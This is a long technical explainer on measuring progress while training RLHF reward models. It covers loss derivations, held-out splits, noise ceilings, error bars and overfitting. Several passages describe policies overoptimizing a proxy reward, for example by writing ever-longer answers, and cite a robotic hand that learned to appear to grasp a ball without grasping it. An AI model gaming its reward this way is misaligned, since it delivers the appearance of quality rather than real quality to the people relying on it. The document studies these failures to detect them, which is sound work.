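# Monitoring Reward Model Training Without Ground Truth: Held-Out Accuracy, Calibration and Other Progress Signals

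## What a reward model learns and why its target cannot be plotted

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for the response. Developers of language models train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores to train another model or to pick among that model's outputs. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers adopted it because nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer, so they also have none to check the reward model against. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) covers methods in which human feedback is the only source of truth about the objective.

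Ordinary curve fitting is much easier to monitor than reward model training. Someone who fits a network to noisy samples of a sine wave can plot the network's output over the true wave at any point in training, see where they differ, and compute the mean squared error between them, which shrinks as the fit improves. A reward model has no true curve to plot. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, treats the reward as a latent utility that no one observes and that the trainer has to infer from choices. Even the annotators don't have a table of scores in mind, so the trainer has only a large set of their noisy choices to work from.

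Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on responses from many language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model's response is just the name Jacob Zuma. Another's names Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update" and adds that political positions change and the reader should check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second. A prompt with two responses and a label showing which one was preferred is a *comparison*. The *policy* is the model that writes the responses or, formally, a probability distribution over responses given a prompt. The *margin* on a comparison is the reward model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the other one.

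One label carries very little information. The Ramaphosa answer is more up to date, longer and more cautious, and this comparison doesn't show which of these the annotator cared about. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a medical question, where the label doesn't show how much the rater valued caution and how much brevity. A reward model has to infer such preferences from many comparisons taken together, and it extrapolates to cases they don't cover.

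### From choices to a loss

Training needs a rule that connects scores, which nobody observes, to choices, which the trainer does observe. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, starts from the assumption that every item i has a positive strength p_i and that a judge prefers i to j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Now write each strength as p_i = exp(r_i), so that the score r_i can be any real number, and divide top and bottom by exp(r_i). The result is

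P(i preferred to j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any real number into a probability. Fitting the scores by maximum likelihood then means minimizing, on average over the comparisons,

loss = −log σ(margin).

Suppose a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.7 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The margin is 1.2, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers Ramaphosa is σ(1.2) ≈ 0.77, and the loss is −log 0.77 ≈ 0.26. If the annotator had picked Zuma, the margin would be −1.2 and the loss about 1.46. A model that scores both answers equally predicts 0.5 and has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69 whichever answer the annotator picks. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin has size 1 − σ(margin), so a comparison the model ranks correctly and confidently hardly changes its parameters, while one it gets badly wrong changes them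 a lot.

The network is usually a pretrained language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the model's internal representation of the last token into a single number. Liu and colleagues note that if the trainer froze everything below that layer, training would reduce to logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors.

The Bradley-Terry model is an assumption about annotators, which Zhao calls deliberately minimal. Real labels also reflect fatigue, task instructions, expertise and disagreement about values, and the formula has no separate term for any of them.

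### Why raw scores cannot track progress

Add 100 to both scores in the example. They become 101.7 and 100.5, the margin is still 1.2, and the probability and the loss are exactly what they were. The same holds if the trainer adds a different constant c(x) for every prompt x, because

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The comparisons do not determine the absolute level of the scores. Two reward models can agree on every preference probability even if one has an average score of 0 and the other 5,000.

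For this reason, the most obvious quantity to plot, the average score, can't show whether a reward model is improving. If the average over a batch of responses climbs from 0.3 to 2.1 during training, the model may have improved, or its scores may have drifted upward without raising the loss. A score of zero doesn't mark a neutral response. A score of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another doesn't show that the first response is better, because the training data contain no comparisons across prompts.

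To compare scores, researchers have to fix the level by convention, which doesn't make the scores more accurate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shift each reward model so that the starting policy's average score is 0. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, took medians and minimums over several reward models, which are meaningless if each model has its own offset c(x). They therefore added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the level toward zero.

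The comparisons do constrain the size of the margins. Doubling every score in the example leaves the ranking unchanged, but it raises the margin to 2.4 and the predicted probability to 0.92, and lowers the loss to 0.09. If annotators prefer such answers only 77% of the time, the doubled model is overconfident, and its average loss over many such comparisons will be higher than the original's. A trainer can check both ranking and confidence against data.

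### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a reward model is *best-of-n*, which samples n responses from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The policy's parameters do not change.

Reinforcement learning does change them. The trainer adjusts the policy so that its responses score higher, and subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The objective, averaged over prompts, is

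expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another, and it is zero when the two are identical. Here it is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference's. Zhao proves that the policy which maximizes this objective gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(r/β). Adding the same constant to r for every response to a prompt multiplies all their weights by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized. The arbitrary level of the scores, which makes them useless as a progress measure, therefore affects neither this policy nor the winner of best-of-n.

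Zhao's formula amplifies a mistaken margin as much as a correct one, so errors in the margin can do harm. A margin of 1.2 multiplies the odds of the preferred response by exp(1.2/β), which is 3.3 when β = 1 and about 160,000 when β = 0.1.

*Regret* measures how much true reward is lost through such mistakes. It is the average true reward of the policy one would get by optimizing the true reward, minus that of the policy one gets by optimizing the learned reward in the same way. If those averages are 2.0 and 1.4, the regret is 0.6. Regret is arguably the quantity a developer cares about most, but computing it requires the true reward. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) points out that earlier work bounding regret by a distance between reward functions assumed access to the true one, an assumption that can fail in RLHF.

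### Gold reward models

Researchers get around the lack of ground truth by simulating it. In the method that Gao and colleagues introduced, a *gold* reward model stands in for the human population. It labels the comparisons, other reward models (the proxies) learn from those labels, and a policy optimizes a proxy. Because the gold model is a network, the experimenters can query it on any response at any time and plot learned reward against "true" reward.

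The gold model in that study had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's earlier InstructGPT work, while the proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers sampled pairs of responses from a policy and labeled the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. They produced 100,000 comparisons this way and held out 10% for testing. The gold model was deliberately larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states formally that the "human reward model" generally lies outside the set of functions that the trained model can represent.

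Results from this artificial setup may not carry over to human labels, mainly because a network's errors may not resemble people's. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), which uses the method, acknowledges that people are less consistent than networks, and Gao and colleagues' labels contained no randomness. Gold models also predict human choices imperfectly. The one in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reached 75.2% accuracy on validation comparisons.

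Shared blind spots are probably worse than either, because a proxy and a gold model built from similar base models may overrate the same flawed outputs. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, are unusually open about this risk. They trained a gold model on Reddit votes over short stories, where it agreed with 79% of held-out votes, and used it to compare policies trained with two kinds of proxy. The gold model, proxies and policies all came from the Qwen3 family. They then used a different judge, also a Qwen3 model, to compare a sample of the outputs. Outputs from policies trained with the kind of proxy the gold model had favoured won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

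The bias in gold-model experiments is hard to correct for, but it is probably optimistic, because when the proxy and gold models share an error, a policy can exploit it and the gold score will still go up. These experiments are good evidence that a failure can happen, but weaker evidence about how soon it happens with human labels.

### Fitting labels, wanting the right thing, behaving well

Judging whether a reward model is good involves three questions, which can have different answers: whether it fits the labels, whether the labels reflect what people want, and whether a policy optimized against it behaves well.

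Fit is the easiest to test. Kaufmann and colleagues list being able to evaluate the reward model in isolation, before training any policy, as an advantage of RLHF. Testing it on held-out comparisons is ordinary supervised learning practice.

A reward model can fit its labels perfectly even when the labels are wrong about which response is better. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses annotators who give the responses limited attention and partly fall back on default habits, such as favouring concise answers or familiar formats. If a habit acts like a bonus that is fixed for each response, Bradley-Terry scores can represent it exactly, and the fitted reward will include it. For example, if annotators' reading of the responses favours A by 0.5 and their habit of picking the shorter answer favours B by 0.8, they will choose B about 57% of the time, and the best-fitting reward model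 will score B higher. Held-out comparisons from the same annotators contain the same habit, so they cannot reveal it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the gold-model method also misses the gap between labels and truth, because it defines the gold labels as the truth. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

A reward model can fit sound labels well and still behave badly. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and size, differing only in their random seeds. On the two tasks with preference labels, the standard deviation of validation accuracy was less than one percentage point, yet two models with different pretraining seeds chose a different best-of-16 response more than half the time. Raychev and colleagues studied reward models that write out a verdict instead of a score. Those that reasoned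 before the verdict agreed with the gold labels more often at every size than those that didn't, but in seven of eight matched settings the policies trained with them reached a lower peak score under the gold model. The two kinds were also trained differently, so the result doesn't isolate reasoning as the cause, but it does show that a better fit need not give a better policy. Part of the explanation is that optimization moves the policy's responses away from the distribution the reward model learned from.

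### Overfitting and overoptimization

A reward model is *overfitting* when it memorizes the training comparisons, so its accuracy on them keeps improving while its accuracy on held-out comparisons stalls or falls. A trainer can see this before using the reward model to train a policy. According to Lambert, the most common precaution is to go through the data only once.

In *overoptimization*, a policy trained against a reward model keeps earning more learned reward while its true quality stalls or, after an initial improvement, declines. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, distinguishes this from overfitting, where the two diverging numbers measure the same task on different data. An overoptimized policy really is getting better at the proxy, but the proxy never exactly matched the goal. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Gao and colleagues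 still see the two problems as related, because overfitting is the special case of Goodhart's law in which the measure is a score on a finite sample.

Answer length shows how a reward model can avoid overfitting and still be exploited by a policy. Suppose that longer answers are always better in the comparisons, as Gao and colleagues imagine, and the reward model learns to score length. It has not memorized anything, and it will do just as well on held-out comparisons, where longer answers are also better. A policy trained against it then writes answers far longer than any in the data, and the scores keep rising even after extra length stops helping. A larger held-out set from the same source would not reveal the problem, because the policy has not yet written the answers that would reveal it.

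## Setting aside comparisons for testing and estimating the best possible score

To measure fit on held-out comparisons, a trainer usually divides the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training), and a test set used rarely, ideally once. The test set stays separate because the checkpoint that scores best out of twenty on the validation set does so partly by luck. A score on any of these sets also means little without knowing the highest score that annotators' disagreements allow and how much of the score is sampling noise.

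### Splitting by prompt

Annotators often judge several responses to the same prompt. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, they ranked between four and nine at a time. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, or 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. If a trainer shuffles all the comparisons and sets aside a random tenth for testing, nearly every test comparison will come from a ranking that also supplied training comparisons. Suppose an annotator ranked A above B above C, and the comparisons of A with B and of B with C went into training. Those two results imply that A beats C, so a model that has merely memorized scores for these three responses will get the test comparison of A with C right.

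The remedy is to assign each prompt, with all its responses and comparisons, to one side of the split. The InstructGPT researchers went further and split by user ID, so that no user's prompts appeared on both sides. They also found that a reward model quickly memorizes related comparisons. When they shuffled the comparisons into one dataset, a single pass caused overfitting, because each response came up in several separate updates. Putting all the comparisons from a prompt into the same update fixed this and improved validation accuracy.

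Lambert describes how trainers unroll a long conversation into many prompts, one for each turn. The later prompts contain the earlier ones, so the whole conversation also has to stay together, in either the training set or the test set.

Near-duplicates are harder to catch. Searching for shared n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) finds copied prompts but misses paraphrases. A trainer can look for those by comparing embeddings, which are vectors that represent a text's meaning. *RouteLLM* (2024) drops any evaluation example whose embedding similarity to a training example reaches 0.95. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines both methods and passes the closest matches to a language model, which judges whether they overlap. A loose rule can delete prompts that share only a genre. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), which filtered writing prompts,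 therefore required a specific detail in common, such as a quoted title or a named entity, as well as n-gram overlap, and removed only 27 of 12,999 prompts. These projects compared training data with evaluation sets, but the same checks work between a trainer's own splits.

### Unseen annotators, later dates and new response sources

A split by prompt tests whether the reward model generalizes to new prompts. The annotators, the collection period and the models that wrote the responses are still the same in the training and test sets. A trainer can build further test sets that change one of these at a time, and should report the score on each separately, since an average would hide a drop on any one of them.

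In 2022, the InstructGPT researchers tested how well reward models predict the preferences of annotators they were not trained on. They split their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this with each group held out in turn. Accuracy was 69.6 ± 0.9% on held-out annotators and 72.4 ± 0.4% on annotators the models had trained on. The drop of 2.8 points suggests that most of what the reward models learned was common to the whole team. But the team was about 40 contractors who had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions, so the result is weak evidence about people outside it.

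To test a reward model on later dates, the natural choice is to hold out the last batch of preference data. According to Lambert, vendors deliver this data in weekly batches, and buyers use the first weeks partly to calibrate the process and throw out more of the data from those weeks. A random split mixes the weeks, while holding out the last batch tests the model on whatever changed during collection, which is closer to how it will be used. Facts also change over time. For example, an answer naming Jacob Zuma as South Africa's president was correct until 2018.

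Holding out response sources tests whether a reward model relies on the style of particular models. In the PRISM example, Flan-T5-XXL, a small older model, wrote the Zuma answer and GPT-4 wrote the Ramaphosa one. If GPT-4 wins most of its comparisons, a reward model can score well by recognizing GPT-4's style, whatever the answer says. A trainer can check for this by keeping every comparison involving certain models out of training, then measuring accuracy on pairs those models wrote.

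### Overlap with public tests

Public benchmarks save the trainer the cost of labelling, but the training data may already contain them. *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used test of whether reward models score the better of two responses higher, warned that some developers might train on the older benchmarks it drew from.

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports an overlap between its own training data and the test. One of its reward models ranked first on RewardBench when the benchmark's maintainers warned that about 5,000 of the training prompts might overlap with the test prompts. A script that looked for shared runs of seven or more words found matches for 673 of RewardBench's roughly 3,000 prompts. The overlap seems to have been unintentional. The maintainers suspected that the language model that generated the training prompts had itself trained on the test prompts.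 Two other popular preference datasets matched 800 and 381 prompts.

When the researchers removed most of the overlapping data and retrained, scores rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger. They should have fallen if the overlap had been inflating them. Liu, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the removed pairs expressed preferences at odds with RewardBench's. Also, the overlap was in prompts, and seeing a prompt with other responses during training helps less than seeing the test comparison itself. The increases could be due to chance, because a score near 94% on 3,000 comparisons has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The case is good evidence that overlap was common, but it provides little evidence about how much overlap helps.

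N-gram searches also miss altered copies, such as maths problems with the numbers changed, which Lambert lists as a known form of contamination. Newer test data protects better. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took the comparisons in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between responses from two anonymous models, and they can collect a new set whenever the old one leaks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses only benchmarks released at most a month before its base model, which leaves little time for them to enter that model's training data.

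### The noise ceiling

Annotators disagree, so no reward model can match every label. The *noise ceiling* is the highest accuracy any model could reach against such labels. A short derivation gives a range for it from the rate a at which two annotators agree. It assumes that

- every label picks one of the two responses, with no ties;
- the labels on a pair are independent draws from one pool of annotators;
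- the agreement rate comes from the same kind of pairs as the test set;
- the reward model does not know who labelled what.

For a given pair, let m be the share of the pool that prefers the more popular response. The best possible guess is the popular response, and it matches a random annotator's label with probability m. Two random annotators agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². Now write m = 1/2 + d, where d lies between 0 and 1/2. The probability of agreement becomes 1/2 + 2d², so over all pairs

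ceiling = 1/2 + average(d), and a = 1/2 + 2 × average(d²).

The average of d can't exceed the square root of the average of d², which gives the upper limit. And because d is at most 1/2, d² is at most d/2, which gives the lower one:

a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2.

For a = 0.73, the ceiling lies between 73% and 84%. It is 73% if annotators are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. It is 84% if all pairs are equally hard, with 84% of annotators preferring the same response in each pair.

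A reward model can therefore score higher than the rate at which people agree with each other. The InstructGPT annotators agreed 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, close to the 73 ± 4% among researchers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The InstructGPT reward models scored 72.4%, which might have been close to the best possible score or about 11 points below it, and we can't tell which from the agreement rate.

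More labels per pair can narrow the range somewhat. *TripScore* (2025), a study of travel planning with three possible labels, assumed that all items were equally hard and turned an agreement rate of 0.717 into a ceiling of 0.839. The rate at which three annotators would all agree, predicted from this ceiling, was close to the observed 0.590. With only two possible labels, this check cannot test that assumption, because the chance that three annotators all agree averages (3a − 1)/2 however the difficulty is spread over the pairs. A fourth annotator adds some information. For a = 0.73, the two extreme cases predict that all four agree on 53% and 50% of pairs, and distinguishing them takes roughly 1,000 pairs with four labels each.

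With more annotators, a trainer can estimate the ceiling directly. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) splits each item's annotators into two groups, builds the ceiling from one group and scores predictions against the other. Using the same labels for both would fit the ceiling to their noise. If a model beats the ceiling by more than sampling error, the method treats this as a warning that the ceiling is too low, the test labels have leaked, or the two figures come from different protocols.

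A ceiling also changes how to interpret a raw score. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had professional designers compare AI-generated graphics, with five designers judging each pair. They put the ceiling for matching a single designer at 74.1%, and a small network trained on their data reached 61.1%. Guessing gets 50%, so the network covered less than half the distance from chance to the ceiling, although they describe it as approaching the ceiling. They also note that the same overall disagreement can come from careless ratings or from groups with consistent but incompatible tastes. In the second case, the ceiling applies only to a model that scores each design the same for every judge, and a model given information about who is judging could exceed it.

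### Sampling error

A different sample of comparisons would have produced a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for an accuracy p measured on n independent items:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For a score of 70% on 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is 1.45 points, so the interval is about ±2.8 points. Narrowing it to ±1 point takes about 8,100 comparisons.

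Comparisons from the same prompt are not independent. If the reward model badly overrates one of five responses, it can get all four comparisons involving that response wrong. With k comparisons per prompt and a correlation ρ between the outcomes of any two, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (k − 1)ρ). For 100 prompts with ten comparisons each and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so ±2.8 points becomes ±5.5, and the 1,000 comparisons give about as much precision as 270 independent ones. Miller measured this factor on three language-model benchmarks with grouped questions and found values of 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05.

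A trainer can avoid estimating ρ by using a bootstrap. The trainer draws whole prompts at random with replacement, recomputes the accuracy, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty in the accuracy. Drawing individual comparisons instead would make the accuracy look more precise than it is. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes the whole-prompt method. Underestimating uncertainty seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

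Labels from the same annotator also form a group. Ten thousand labels from five people mostly show what those five people prefer. By contrast, the Chatbot Arena set that Frick and colleagues released has 16,038 labels from 6,120 people.

### Comparing two checkpoints

Suppose one checkpoint scores 70.0% on 1,000 comparisons and a later one scores 71.0% on the same comparisons. An easy batch raises both scores, so the standard error of the difference is usually smaller than it would be if each checkpoint were scored on a separate set. With separate sets it would be about 2.0 points, far too large to tell whether a one-point gain is real.

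The comparisons that both checkpoints get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference. Say the two differ on 80 comparisons, and the later checkpoint is right on 45 of them and the earlier one on 35. The gain is (45 − 35)/1,000, or 1.0 point, and its standard error is

√((80/1,000 − 0.01²)/1,000) ≈ 0.9 points.

Pairing has made the estimate as precise as one from about five times as many unpaired comparisons, but it still isn't precise enough to show which checkpoint is better. The 95% interval runs from −0.8 to +2.8 points, and 80 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 45 to 35 about 31% of the time. If checkpoints keep differing on 8% of comparisons, a trainer needs around 6,300 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of one point, and more if several share a prompt.

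A trainer who compares many checkpoints will also find some "significant" differences by chance. *evalci* corrects for this across every pair of models compared, including any the user might leave out of the write-up.

### Repeat labels and majority votes

A trainer with money for 3,000 labels could label 3,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs three times. More pairs are better for measuring accuracy, because repeat labels average out label noise but don't reduce the error from which pairs happened to be in the test. If every pair has an 84% majority and the reward model scores 70%, single labels on 3,000 pairs give an interval of ±1.6 points, compared with ±2.1 for three labels on each of 1,000 pairs.

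You can't measure the agreement rate with only one label per pair, so it makes sense to have a second annotator label a small random subset without seeing the first labels. With 500 of these pairs, an agreement rate of 73% has a margin of error of about 4 points, which is precise enough for a rough estimate of the best possible score.

The choice is different for training data. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared cheap, unreliable labels with good ones that cost ten times as much. Cheap labels alone worked best for small budgets, good labels alone for large budgets, and a mixture for budgets in between.

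Some test sets replace individual labels with a majority vote, which can raise the ceiling. If every pair has an 84% majority, a vote of five annotators raises it from 84% to 97%. If annotators are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others, it stays at 73%, because the vote on an evenly split pair is still a coin toss. Accuracy against votes is therefore not comparable with accuracy against single labels. A majority label is also the same for a 3–2 vote as for a 5–0 vote, although a good reward model should be much less confident about the first, so the individual labels are worth keeping. Dropping the close votes makes the test easier and less like the pairs the reward model will have to judge.

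### Fresh responses from the current policy

A test set goes out of date as the policy changes. The InstructGPT researchers collected new comparisons on their current best policy between rounds of training, although most of their data still came from policies not yet trained with reinforcement learning. Lambert considers data from the model being trained, or a close relative of it, important for RLHF, but notes that the evidence for this is not well documented.

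It makes sense to refresh the test set after each round of policy training, or earlier if the policy's responses have moved outside the range of the training comparisons, for instance by becoming much longer. To refresh it, the trainer uses the current policy to generate new responses to held-out prompts and has annotators compare them. The old test set is still useful for tracking reward models over time.

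Accuracy will often be lower on the fresh set, but this need not mean that the reward model has failed. Two responses from one policy tend to be closer in quality than responses from two different models, and annotators agree less on close pairs, so the best possible accuracy is also lower. Double-labelling part of the fresh set shows how much of the drop comes from this lower agreement. Accuracy on some kinds of fresh pairs predicts the trained policy's quality better than accuracy on others.

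### Errors that training and test labels share

Random labelling mistakes do surprisingly little harm in training. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets and trained four models on each. In 13 of the 16 combinations, the reward model kept more than 90% of its peak accuracy. The flips mostly made its predictions less confident without reversing them. The worst case kept 79% of its peak. If that peak were 70%, accuracy would fall to 55%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

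Systematic mistakes, such as a habit of favouring longer answers, are worse, because the test labels share them. Suppose that on 30% of pairs the longer response is worse, but 80% of annotators choose it anyway. On the other 70% of pairs, 85% of annotators choose the better response. A reward model that has learned the annotators' bias towards length scores 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 80 = 83.5%. One that always prefers the better response scores 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 20 = 65.5%, so the better model looks 18 points worse. The annotators would agree with each other about 73% of the time, much like InstructGPT's, so their agreement rate wouldn't reveal the problem. Splitting the data differently doesn't help, because every part has the same bias, and neither does testing on unseen annotators if they share it.

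OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports a version of this problem from an earlier project, in which annotators had often given high ratings that then shaped the models trained on them. Lambert lists several other biases that annotators can pass on, including a preference for flattery, certain formatting and responses that begin well. He also asks whether the person who writes a prompt should judge the responses, since that person may favour the response that agrees with them.

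The annotator can also be another reward model. In the Skywork-Reward data, a reward model called ArmoRM labelled the preferred response in 59,539 of the 81,973 comparisons. Liu, Zeng and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often scored responses from a small Llama model above those from much larger ones, and attributed this to bias. They lowered the small model's scores when choosing which pairs to keep, but this did not change which response in a pair counted as preferred. When they retrained after removing the overlap with RewardBench, they used a validation set from the same ArmoRM-labelled data to decide when to stop training. Any mistake that ArmoRM makes consistently would count as a correct answer in that set.

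To find shared errors, a trainer needs labels from a different process. Specialists with more time can relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels, and the pairs where they consistently overrule the annotators show the direction of the bias. Where a program can check the answer, the test needs no human judgment. Frick and colleagues built part of their benchmark this way, using unit tests for code and known answers for mathematics, but no such check exists for tact or good advice.

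## Reading the training and validation loss curves

People training a reward model usually watch two loss curves. The training loss is the average of −log σ(margin) over each new batch of training comparisons. The validation loss is the same average over the validation set, computed at intervals without updating the model. Early in training, a lower value of either loss is better. Later, the validation loss can climb well above its lowest point while the model still ranks held-out pairs as accurately as before.

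### Where the loss starts and how low it can go

A model that cannot tell responses apart has a loss of ln 2, about 0.693. A new reward model tends to start slightly above that because the layer that produces the score begins with random weights. If the random margins have a standard deviation of 1, the starting loss is about 0.81. A loss still near 0.69 after many updates means the model has not learned to distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones, perhaps because a bug has scrambled the labels.

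The lowest possible loss is not zero, because annotators disagree. If a share m of them prefer the more popular response, the best prediction is m, and its expected loss is

−m ln m − (1 − m) ln(1 − m).

The lowest expected loss a model can reach on a pair is 0 if annotators are unanimous, 0.44 if 84% prefer the same response, and 0.693 if they split evenly. The average over all pairs is the floor for the loss. Under the assumptions behind the noise ceiling, the floor is between 0.37 and 0.44 if two annotators agree 73% of the time. A validation loss of 0.50 would then be 60 to 76% of the way from random guessing to the floor. If the training loss falls clearly below the floor, the network has memorized labels, because no general rule could predict them that well.

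### Same ranking, higher loss

Suppose a validation set has four pairs, with margins 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The model ranks three of the four correctly, so its accuracy is 75%. Each correct pair has a loss of 0.474 and the wrong one 0.974, for an average of 0.599. If every margin is multiplied by six, the ranking stays the same, but each correct pair has a loss of 0.049 and the wrong one 3.049. The average loss rises to 0.799, which is worse than guessing would give.

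The best common size for these margins makes the predicted probability equal the accuracy. Since σ(ln 3) = 0.75, that size is ln 3, about 1.10.

| Size of every margin | Predicted probability | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 75% | 0.599 |
| 1.10 | 0.75 | 75% | 0.562 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 75% | 0.799 |

Training pushes margins past the size that minimizes validation loss. Once a model ranks its training pairs correctly, widening their margins always lowers the training loss further, because −log σ(margin) never reaches zero. On held-out pairs, wider margins lower the loss slightly where the ranking is right and raise it a lot where the ranking is wrong. When validation loss rises and validation accuracy stays flat, the model has become overconfident but still ranks held-out pairs about as accurately as before.

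To check this, a trainer can multiply all the validation margins by a positive constant, trying many values and recording the lowest loss. If this rescaled loss stays flat while the raw loss rises, only the size of the margins has changed. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) similarly tried a list of scales for the true reward and kept the one that gave the highest likelihood, in order to compare how well different models of choice explained people's preferences. Rescaling can also correct overconfidence in a finished reward model, which is a calibration problem.

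Rescaling doesn't help if the overconfidence is concentrated in the model's mistakes. Suppose the four margins become 1, 1, 1 and −4. Accuracy is still 75%, but the loss is 1.24, and multiplying the margins by a positive constant can't bring it below 0.693. The size of a margin is now misleading, because the largest one is on the pair the model ranks incorrectly.

### Why reward models overfit so quickly

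A comparison consists of two long texts and a single binary label. A large network can find something distinctive in almost any pair of texts and use it to memorize the label. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found that this happens even when training changes only a small part of the network, in their case 22.5 million parameters added to a model of about one billion. They ran the training 25 times on different subsets of each of two datasets, PRISM (57,900 comparisons) and Community (137,000). Validation loss and accuracy were both best after one pass over the data (an *epoch*). After three epochs, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community.

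When a reward model is trained for several epochs, its training loss curve looks like a staircase, with a sharp drop at the start of each new epoch. During the first epoch, the trainer computes the loss on each batch before the model has learned from it, so the training curve is almost a held-out curve. From the second epoch on, the model has already trained on every pair, and the drop reflects how much it has memorized. A training loss that falls at each epoch boundary while the validation loss doesn't is therefore a clear sign of memorization.

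Verhoeven and colleagues also measured which pairs the models memorized. Each pair was in the training data for 20 of the 25 runs, so the researchers could compare the probability the models gave its preferred response with and without training on it. The models mostly memorized easy pairs, where users liked one response much more than the other. Training on such a pair made a model more confident about it, but helped much less with equally easy pairs the model hadn't seen. The researchers' explanation is that widening the margin on a pair the model already gets right is a safe way to lower the loss. For the PRISM models, the loss included a term based on users' ratings, which may partly explain the result. The Community models showed the same pattern without such a term, so they are better evidence.

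Reusing responses within a pass can cause overfitting just as adding passes can, which is why InstructGPT's shuffled comparisons led to overfitting. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, each of K ranked responses could be used in K − 1 separate updates, or eight when K is nine. Putting all of a prompt's comparisons into one update improved the validation loss. It also saved computation, because each response went through the network once instead of eight times.

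Even with this batching, the InstructGPT researchers found that making more than one pass over the data quickly led to an obvious rise in validation loss, whereas changing the learning rate (the size of each update) by up to 50% made little difference.

### Current practice on passes and early stopping

One pass is still the usual choice, but recent projects have had mixed results with more. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model of that name, describes a "catastrophic collapse" in performance when reward models made a second pass over the same data. Cohere instead trained in two stages, first with one pass over about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, then on about 350,000 better ones. *RewardBench 2* (2025), the successor to the benchmark discussed earlier, cites several recent projects with strong results from two or more passes. Its researchers tried one, two and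 three passes when training 120 reward models of their own.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained on 15 million comparisons without repeating any, then fine-tuned on smaller datasets of 7,000 to 800,000 comparisons for at least two passes, keeping the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. This is called *early stopping*, although a trainer can also let the run continue, save checkpoints at regular intervals and choose one afterwards.

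The number of passes that worked for another team is a poor guide, because the learning rate, dataset size and reuse of responses also affect how fast a model memorizes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) avoids reuse almost entirely by making 300 pairs of responses for each prompt, with no response in more than one pair, and training on them only once.

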